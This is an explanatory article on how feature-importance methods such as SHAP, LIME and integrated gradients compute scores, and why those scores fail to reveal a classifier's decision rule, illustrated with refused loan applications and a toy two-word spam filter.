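# Feature-importance explanations of classifiers, and why they do not give a decision rule

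## What does a feature-importance explanation say?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or refuse. Most classifiers now learn to do this from past examples, and what they learn is often too complicated for a person to interpret directly. A feature-importance explanation is one way to account for a classifier's output. It gives each input, or feature, a number called an importance score, which expresses how much that feature influenced the output. The person receiving the explanation usually sees only the few features with the highest scores.

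Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, imagine an applicant who is turned down by a credit-scoring system and learns that the two most important features were annual income and loan amount. This explanation may be accurate, but the applicant still cannot tell whether a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough, whether both would have had to change, or by how much. Even changing both might not have been enough.

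### One refused application

The same three researchers also studied the problem in real data, using records of 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They used 70% of the records to train a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The model used twelve features, including income, loan amount, monthly installment, debt-to-income ratio and length of credit history. Its output for each applicant is the score, here the estimated probability of default.

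To turn the model's scores into decisions, the researchers simulated a lender that refused everyone whose estimated probability of default was above 23%, although every borrower in the data had in fact received a loan. Real lenders may use more steps. For example, they can combine the probability with the interest rate to calculate expected profit, and so approve a fairly risky borrower who will pay a high enough rate. An explanation of the estimated probability therefore does not necessarily explain why a lender refused credit.

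One refused applicant, whom the researchers label Loan 4, wanted to borrow $12,372 more than the average and earned $15,065 less. If the applicant could change only income and loan amount, SHAP, a widely used method for computing importance scores, gives each a score of 0.5, even when the researchers apply it to the decision itself instead of the probability. The researchers also fed altered applications to the system and found that replacing either the loan amount or the income alone with the average was enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the importance scores were still 0.5 each.

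So an applicant who has only those two numbers cannot tell which lender they are dealing with, or what to do next. Asking for a smaller loan is enough under the 23% threshold, but the stricter one also requires a higher income.

It is just as hard to guess how large a change is needed, and the guess can be badly wrong. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a study of "even if" explanations, gives the made-up example of Cora, who applies for a $14,318 loan and is refused. The bank tells her it would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397, about 90% less. A longer version of the feedback adds the reason, that she is 57. If Cora had instead received a list of important features with the loan amount near the top, she might well have applied for a smaller loan.

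### Local, global, and compared with whom

The explanations so far are local, meaning each concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the classifier as a whole. People use the word "importance" for both, which causes some confusion. *XAI-Arena* (2026) covers five widely used explanation methods, including permutation importance, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over all cases. Income could rank first on that measure and still have made no difference to a particular refusal.

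Most of these methods are also "post hoc", meaning that they are applied after training. A separate procedure gives the finished classifier inputs and records the outputs. The alternative is to build a classifier that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, which applies a short series of tests to the features. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, that means replacing the system in use, which is not always possible. With post hoc explanations, the lender can also change the model and keep the format of its explanations, and the applicant does not need to know anything about how the model works.

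Calling a loan amount "too large" means comparing it with a baseline. For Loan 4, the researchers first used the average as the baseline. They then used a prediction of each feature from the applicant's other features, made by models fitted to the applicants whom the system would approve. Against this second baseline, the loan was $1 too large instead of $12,372, and the shortfall in income grew from $15,065 to $32,926, so income alone now accounted for the refusal.

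Importance scores also shift with the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a declined applicant whose leading factor changed to revolving credit, such as credit card borrowing, when the comparison group consisted of approved applicants whose records of late payment were more like the applicant's. The applicant's record and the model did not change. Even the order of the factors therefore depends on a comparison that the applicant rarely gets to see.

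### Three forms of answer

People who ask "why was I refused?" generally have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) call the class that the classifier gave the fact, and the class that the questioner compares it with the foil. For the loan applicant, the fact is refusal and the foil is approval. Van der Waa and colleagues observe that methods that list features answer only "Why this output?", which names no foil. This hardly matters when there are two classes, because the foil must be the other class. It matters more if the lender can also approve a smaller sum or charge a higher rate, because it is then unclear which alternative the refusal is being compared with.

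A contrastive explanation names the foil, the outcome that could have occurred instead. The best-known kind states a change that would have produced that outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender refusing a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. The applicant learns the size of one change that would have been sufficient if everything else had stayed the same.

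A decision rule is a condition on feature values that determines the decision, such as "if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, refuse". *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, treats such a rule as a separate part of an explanation. In its experiment on credit decisions, some participants saw which features mattered, how much, and in which direction, along with some background on the data. Others saw the same information plus a rule of the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". This comparison makes sense only if the importance information does not already contain the rule.

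Here are the three forms for Loan 4, with the other ten features unchanged. The rules follow from the changes that Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested.

| Form of answer | Lender refuses above 23% | Lender refuses above 20.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Loan amount 0.5, income 0.5 | Loan amount 0.5, income 0.5 |
| Contrastive statement | With an average loan amount, or with an average income, the lender would have approved | With an average loan amount and an average income, the lender would have approved |
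| If-then rule | If the loan is this large **and** the income this low, refuse | If the loan is this large **or** the income this low, refuse |

The two lenders differ by one small word, and a column of numbers has no place for it.

The table makes the other two forms look slightly better than they are. It allows each feature only two values, the applicant's own and the average, so even the rules don't specify where between those values the decision changes. It also leaves out ten of the twelve features. When the researchers let all twelve vary, they found fifteen minimal combinations of changes that would have got Loan 4 approved, so a lender who reports one of them omits fourteen others. A rule that covered every case would be even longer.

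One form of explanation can also be built from another. The method of van der Waa and colleagues, for example, produces contrastive explanations from rules. In their sample dialogue about iris species, the system's first output is that one measurement should be smaller and another larger for the flower to count as the other species. When the user asks "How much smaller and larger?", the system gives cut-off values.

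### From rules to scores

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to explain a neural network mostly tried to extract rules from it. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree to imitate it. There were already enough rule-extraction techniques that year for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) reported that most work on extracting knowledge from networks had still focused on rules.

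Importance scores became the usual choice of explanation after 2016. LIME came out that year and SHAP in 2017, and both produce these scores for any classifier. The evidence for this trend is fairly good in finance. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority collected answers from 118 firms. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and the two most popular were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

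Smaller counts from other fields give similar results. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 studies and the next most common method, a technique for images, in seven. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP and seven LIME. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports SHAP in 39 of 56 scientific papers that used explainable AI, but "SHAP" was one of the search terms, so that share is probably too high.

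Rules did not disappear, least of all in lending. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* extracts them from credit-risk models in seconds.

### What a reader may infer

SHAP and similar methods divide the difference between a score and a baseline among the features. If an applicant's estimated risk is above the baseline, for example, the method can correctly show how much of the difference goes to income. The problem is what a reader may infer from these shares. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that their criticism is not an indictment of the methods, whose designers did not set out to explain decisions. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) similarly describes SHAP and LIME as diagnostic, because they help to show why an applicant was rated high risk but not which concrete changes would be enough to improve the assessment.

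Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, worked this out for an applicant, "Alex", who wants a higher credit card limit and has an approval score of 31. They put four questions to nine people without training in machine learning:

- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given feature push the score up or down?
- If that value increased, would the score go up or down?
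- What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

A local list of importance scores is enough to answer the first two questions, but not the others. Even so, four of the nine participants used it to answer the question about increasing a value, and three used it to advise Alex. One of them reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and should go up. That doesn't follow, because a feature can contribute negatively when its value is too low, like Loan 4's income, or when it is too high, like the loan amount.

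The researchers then ran a larger online study, in which 54 participants saw importance scores with only a brief note on what they convey. Participants answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly. Every question also offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct when the scores could not settle the question, but participants chose it in only 28.7% of those cases. Most participants knew little about AI, which limits what the study can show about data scientists but matters less here, since most refused applicants also know little about AI.

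A written explanation can also turn importance shares into advice before the applicant reads it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a refusal letter that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from SHAP scores for a case in the German Credit data, a standard research data set. The letter gives a 70% likelihood of credit risk against a threshold of 25%, and names the length of the loan as the most influential factor. It suggests a much shorter loan, "ideally closer to 18 months". The letter is fully faithful by the study's measures, with every value, sign and rank correct, but those measures concern the importance scores. The letter does not state whether an 18-month loan would bring the risk down from 70% to 25%.

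## How do the main methods compute importance?

Most importance methods change a classifier's inputs and measure the effect on its output. They differ in which inputs they change, by how much, and how they treat the other features. These differences are easy to see in a function small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a spam filter looks for two words, "free" and "prize", and computes the score

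f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the email contains "free" and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same job for "prize". "Free" alone gives a score of 1 and "prize" alone gives 2. The two together give 6, because the last term adds another 3 when both words are present. Statisticians call such a term an interaction. The email to explain contains both words, and the baseline is an email with neither, which scores 0.

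### Shuffling or removing a feature

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 along with random forests (large collections of decision trees), is a global method, so it gives no scores for a single email. The user needs a set of cases with known classes and first measures the classifier's error on them. The user then shuffles one feature, so that each email gets the "prize" entry of some other email, and measures the error again:

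importance of feature j = error after shuffling j − error before

Permutation importance measures how much a classifier's accuracy depends on a feature. The user shuffles the feature's values across cases, so the baseline is the feature's own values in the other cases. If the error rises from 5% to 12%, the importance is 7 percentage points. Two features that carry nearly the same information can both have low importance, because the classifier still has one of them when the user shuffles the other.

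The simplest local method removes one feature at a time:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Removal methods measure how much the classifier's score falls when only one feature is missing. Deleting "free" from the email takes the score from 6 to 2, so "free" gets an importance of 4. Deleting "prize" takes it from 6 to 1, so "prize" gets 5. These add up to 9, although there are only 6 points to explain, because each word gets full credit for the interaction between them. If either word alone were enough to produce the score of 6, both would get zero.

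Methods that measure a feature's importance by removing it must define "missing", since most classifiers cannot run with a gap in the input. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko averaged the predictions over the feature's possible values, weighted by how common each value is. For images, the usual method, called occlusion, replaces one patch at a time with a reference value.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

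A gradient is a slope. It answers the question "If this feature changed very slightly, how fast would the output change?":

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the spam filter with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the slope for "free" is 1 + 3x₂ = 4 and the slope for "prize" is 2 + 3x₁ = 5. These match the removal scores only because f is a straight line in each feature when the other stays fixed, and each feature is exactly 1 away from its baseline. The two methods generally differ. For example, if a lender recorded income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the gradient for income would shrink by a factor of 1,000, but the removal score would stay the same.

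The gradient uses no baseline. For image classifiers, researchers often show the size of each pixel's gradient as brightness in a picture called a saliency map. Of the several variants, gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

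Gradients can miss features that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the case x:

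score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. The method averages the feature's slope along this line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled. On the way to the email in the example, both features equal α at every point. The slope for "free" is therefore 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5, and the slope for "prize" is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5. (No email contains half of the word "free", but neural networks represent words as lists of numbers, so they can compute an output for the points in between.)

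These scores answer the question "As all the features move together from the baseline to this case, how much of the change in output comes through each one?" They add up to 6, which is exactly the difference between the output for this email and the output for the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness:

sum of the scores = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because the small changes in output along the path from the baseline must add up to the whole change. When the baseline is a collection of cases, completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over those cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and proves limits on what complete scores can reveal.

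The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a list of zeros for words. They recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores account for the output itself. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because it matches the baseline, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being black.

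### LIME's local fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route with LIME. They fitted a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. In outline:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
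4. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.

The coefficients of the fitted formula are the importance scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The question is "Which simple linear formula best imitates the classifier near this case?"

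LIME's baseline depends on how the user makes the copies. In text, it is usually the absence of the word, and in images, LIME replaces a patch with the average of its neighbours. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for tables of numbers, such as loan applications. This version draws artificial applicants with the same means and spread as the data, regardless of which applicant is being explained, and applies the weights afterwards. The paper also reports that LIME's results tended to be unstable.

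The spam filter has only four possible copies, with outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 6. If all four have the same weight and there is no penalty, the best linear formula is

g = −0.75 + 2.5x₁ + 3.5x₂

The scores are the same as for integrated gradients, but the formula gives the wrong output for every copy. It gives 5.25 instead of 6 for the original email, and −0.75 instead of 0 for the email with neither word. No linear formula can reproduce the interaction. LIME measures the resulting error with its "explanation fit", the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for, which is 0.89 here.

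However, LIME normally gives more weight to copies closer to the original, rather than weighting all copies equally. If each deleted word halves a copy's weight, the scores become 3 and 4. As the weights concentrate further on copies close to the original, the scores approach 4 and 5, the same as the gradient. The width of the neighbourhood therefore affects how much of the interaction each word's score includes, and people who see only the final scores cannot tell what width was used.

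### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them into SHAP, in which the players are features and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

This method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. The spam filter has two features, so there are two possible orders. If "free" comes first, it adds 1 and "prize" then adds 5. If "prize" comes first, it adds 2 and "free" then adds 4. On average, "free" adds 2.5 and "prize" adds 3.5.

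With d features, the formula is

score of feature i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the expected output, over all orders, when the value of feature i becomes known.

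SHAP normally uses a whole data set as its baseline, because the output when no features are known is the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with the average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large its weight. Främling and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME measure "influence" instead of importance, because the scores combine how much a feature matters with how favourable its current value is.

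Much of SHAP's authority comes from a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the baseline term must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its score must not fall. However, the theorem assumes a definition of v, and more than one is reasonable.

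Exact Shapley values are expensive, because the number of feature sets doubles with every feature. Twelve features, as in the Lending Club model, give 4,096 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that make the result a Shapley value:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

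where k is the number of features that copy z keeps and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when a copy keeps all features or none, which forces the fitted formula to be exactly right for the case and for the baseline. For the spam filter this again gives 2.5 and 3.5, but the intercept is now 0 instead of −0.75. A separate algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees.

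### Where the interaction goes

The methods differ mainly in how they treat the 3 points that appear only when both words are present.

| Method | "free" | "prize" | Sum | The interaction's 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 to each word |
| Gradient | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 to each word |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 1.5 to each word |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 1.5 to each word |
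| Linear fit, equal weights | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 1.5 to each word |

In a second filter, h = 2.5x₁ + 3.5x₂, the words do not interact. It also gives this email a score of 6, and integrated gradients and Shapley values again assign 2.5 to "free" and 3.5 to "prize". But if the sender deletes "prize", the email's score falls to 2.5 under the second filter and to 1 under the first. Someone who has only the complete scores cannot tell which filter produced them.

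A reader with both kinds of list could detect the interaction, because it adds 3 points to the total of the removal scores, which is 9 for the first filter and 6 for the second. But with many features, a surplus like this does not identify which ones interact, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

Some methods also score pairs of features. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, would give 1 to "free", 2 to "prize" and 3 to the pair, and together these scores reproduce the original function. Explanations that include pairs are longer, since twelve features form 66 pairs.

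The even split doesn't always hold either. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller value, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values assign half to each feature. Both sets of scores are complete, and the researchers concede that preferring one over the other is "somewhat subjective".

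### How often the methods disagree

The methods often produce different lists for real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods in their work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). 22 of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

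Almost all of them (24) thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, which fits the different units in the worked example. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and with which sign. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement:** the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
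- **Sign agreement:** the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** the share that match in both position and sign.
- **Rank correlation:** how similarly the two methods order a chosen set of features, from −1 to 1.
- **Pairwise rank agreement:** the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

For example, if one list is income, debt, age and the other is debt, income, age, then feature agreement is perfect but rank agreement is one third.

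The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, so the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top eleven words.

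On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of the disagreement between methods follows from their formulas. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, whereas gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. On COMPAS and the credit data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but agreement across the pairs was weak. Someone who receives one method's list of important features could therefore have received quite a different list from another method, though the disagreement does not show that any particular method is wrong.

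Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of such explanations to 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. About as often, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying if the explanation is meant to show whether the classifier has learned something unexpected.

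### Do the scores depend on the classifier?

Two methods can disagree while both describe the classifier correctly, but each method's scores should at least change when the classifier does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and by training networks on images with shuffled labels. In both cases they compared the new saliency maps with those of the properly trained network.

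Gradient maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps even after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so part of the picture appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

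These results were influential, but they do not settle how good each method is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed. A convincing-looking map is still weak evidence, since an edge detector can produce one too.

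Importance scores have a similar problem on text. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) with random labels. Because nothing in the sequences could predict the labels, the models did no better than chance, and the top importance score should have fallen about equally often on every position and every token.

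In sequences of periods and commas, the top gradient scores for ModernBERT were heavily concentrated at the start of the text. Integrated gradients spread the top scores more evenly across positions but tended to score periods higher than commas. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the explanation for every combination of model, method and data set.

Some of these biases may come from the models, which can react more strongly to a first word even when it is useless. But the methods showed different biases for the same model, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Kamp and colleagues also tested real sentences about causes and effects. In both settings, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. The newer model was not consistently less biased than the older one.

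### Choices that explanations leave unstated

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these problems to choices that users of the methods rarely report. They name five:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare with
- which path to take from the baseline to the case
- how to generate altered copies
- for methods that work backwards through a network, what quantity to pass from layer to layer.

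The spam filter's importance scores depend on the baseline, just as Loan 4's did. If the baseline is an email that already contains "free", there are only 5 points to explain, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values assign all of them to "prize". The scores for "free" and "prize" are then 0 and 5 instead of 2.5 and 3.5. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that neither result is an error, because each comes from a different comparison.

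The meaning of "absent" matters most when features are correlated. Suppose half of all emails contain both "free" and "prize" and the other half contain neither, so the average score is 3. One way to compute SHAP values is to fill in an absent word at random from other emails, regardless of which word is present. This gives 1.25 to "free" and 1.75 to "prize". The other way is to use only emails that match the known word. Both words then get 1.5, because knowing whether one is present reveals whether the other is. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the second way but often compute it the first way, as an approximation that assumes independent features.

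Researchers disagree about which version is better. The first reflects how the filter itself treats each word, but it relies on emails that never occur, such as one with "free" and without "prize". The classifier wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output may mean little. Sarpong and Commey describe how a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a classifier that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so that the explanations look harmless.

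They interpret the other failures in the same way. Gradients depend only on the immediate neighbourhood of the case, so they miss a feature when the output is flat there. Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 test because of its modified rule for passing values backwards. They also argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both methods are based on the same choices. Before treating a disagreement as real, a user should check that both methods explain the same output, define features in the same way, share a baseline, and use enough samples.

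Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report importance scores, including the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples and the method's known failures. Following it would make many published scores easier to interpret. But none of the items covers interactions between features, so a report on the spam filter could meet all ten and still omit the fact that the two words have more effect together than separately.

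## Why do the scores not give the decision rule?

Importance methods usually divide a model's score among its features. To reach a decision, the system must also compare that score with a threshold, and changing the threshold can change the decision rule. The spam filter from the previous section gives an email 1 point for "free" alone, 2 for "prize" alone and 6 for both. Suppose an email provider blocks every email whose score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 1, either word is enough. If it is 2, only "prize" matters, and if it is 5, the email must contain both words. For an email with both, the Shapley values are 2.5 for "free" and 3.5 for "prize" in all three cases.

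Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed three small examples of how importance scores can mislead people about a decision. Each example has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, which are 1 if present and 0 if absent. All three are present in the case being explained, and the baseline is 0 for each. The system decides "yes" if the model's output is at least 1. The importance scores are exact Shapley values, so the results are not due to approximation error.

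### A high importance score with no effect on the decision

In the first example, the system computes

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

which is 22 when all three features are present. The Shapley values are the averages over the six possible orders:

| Order | Effect of A₁ | Effect of A₂ | Effect of A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
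| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6** | **6** | **10** |

The decision rule is "A₁ or A₂", but A₃ gets the highest importance score. A₃ adds points only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough for a "yes". If both are absent, the classifier's score is 0 with or without A₃, so A₃ never affects the decision.

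The Shapley values describe the score correctly but leave out the threshold. Points beyond the threshold count in full towards a feature's importance, although they do not affect the decision. In lending, a feature like A₃ might raise an applicant's estimated risk from 40% to 60% when the lender already refuses everyone above 23%.

### The same scores for "or" and "and"

One remedy is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. This solves the problem with A₃, whose importance falls to 0, while A₁ and A₂ get 0.5 each.

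However, a system with the score A₁A₂, which says "yes" only if both features are present, also gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A₃ has no effect in either system, so only the order of the other two matters:

| Order | Rule "A₁ or A₂" | Rule "A₁ and A₂" |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ before A₂ | A₁ gets 1, A₂ gets 0 | A₁ gets 0, A₂ gets 1 |
| A₂ before A₁ | A₁ gets 0, A₂ gets 1 | A₁ gets 1, A₂ gets 0 |
| **Average** | **0.5 each** | **0.5 each** |

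The feature that comes first gets all the credit under "or", and the feature that comes last gets it under "and". Averaging over the orders removes this difference, which is why Loan 4 had the same scores under both lenders. But someone who wants to reverse the decision has to change both features under "or" and only one under "and".

A feature's Shapley value may not match the effect of changing that feature alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to averaging, since that effect is only one of the many averaged to get the Shapley value. The two can therefore differ in size. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each feature averages 0 across the data and equals 1 in the case being explained. All three features have a Shapley value of 1, but changing X₂ or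 X₃ to its average lowers the output by 2, while changing X₁ to its average lowers it by only 1.

### A score of zero for a feature that matters

A feature with no importance at all can still change the decision. In the third example, the system computes

score = A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

and decides "yes" if only A₁ is present, if only A₂ is present, or if all three are. The Shapley values are once again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But in the case to explain, removing A₃ alone turns the "yes" into a "no", just as removing A₁ or A₂ would. A₃ gets zero because its effects cancel out:

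| Already present | Share of orders | Output without A₃ | Output with A₃ | Effect of A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A₁ nor A₂ | 2 in 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ only | 1 in 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A₂ only | 1 in 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 2 in 6 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Here the scores leave out direction. A₃ counts in favour of "yes" if both other features are present and against it if only one is, and a single number cannot represent both effects.

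The sign of a feature's score can suggest the wrong direction of change, even when the model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues use the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a bell curve around 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the highest possible, and any change to x would lower it. But x is above average and its Shapley value is +2, so the person might conclude that a higher x would be even better.

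### How large a change, and in what range

Features like A₁ can only change in one way. For income or debt, applicants also need to know which values would lead to a different decision, and those values can be surprising. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, studied a public credit data set with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One refused applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them at anything below 50.4%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got the loan by changing income alone, but only by earning at least 581 less.

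Lists of important features contain none of this. The researchers looked for features that could each reverse a refusal alone, at every value past some cut-off, and in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included one. This is partly due to the model, since a lender could rule out such jumps by using a linear one. But an applicant who sees only the list cannot tell whether the lender has done so.

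Using a simpler model doesn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the credit-scoring company FICO and listed the four most important features for each refused applicant. Only 22.7% of SHAP lists and 7.3% of LIME lists included a feature that could have reversed the refusal on its own. When the researchers left out features that applicants cannot change, such as age, the SHAP figure rose to 29.7%. Even a perfect list could have included such a feature for only 41.0% of the refused applicants, because 36.8% needed to change at least two features and 22.2% could not have got approval by any change.

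### Three business cases

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also compared SHAP with counterfactual explanations in three business settings, using real data and simulated decisions. Each counterfactual explanation is a change set, a set of features chosen so that moving all of them to their baseline values reverses the decision, but moving only some of them does not.

In the first setting, the Lending Club data, Loan 4 had fifteen change sets. Another refused applicant, Loan 1, wanted to borrow $28,000 and had the same most important features according to SHAP, but only six change sets. The two applicants shared only one change set, which was changing the loan amount to the average. For Loan 1, income appeared in five of the six change sets, but always with another change, such as a longer credit history. If both applicants had read their scores and raised their income to the average, only Loan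 4 would have been approved.

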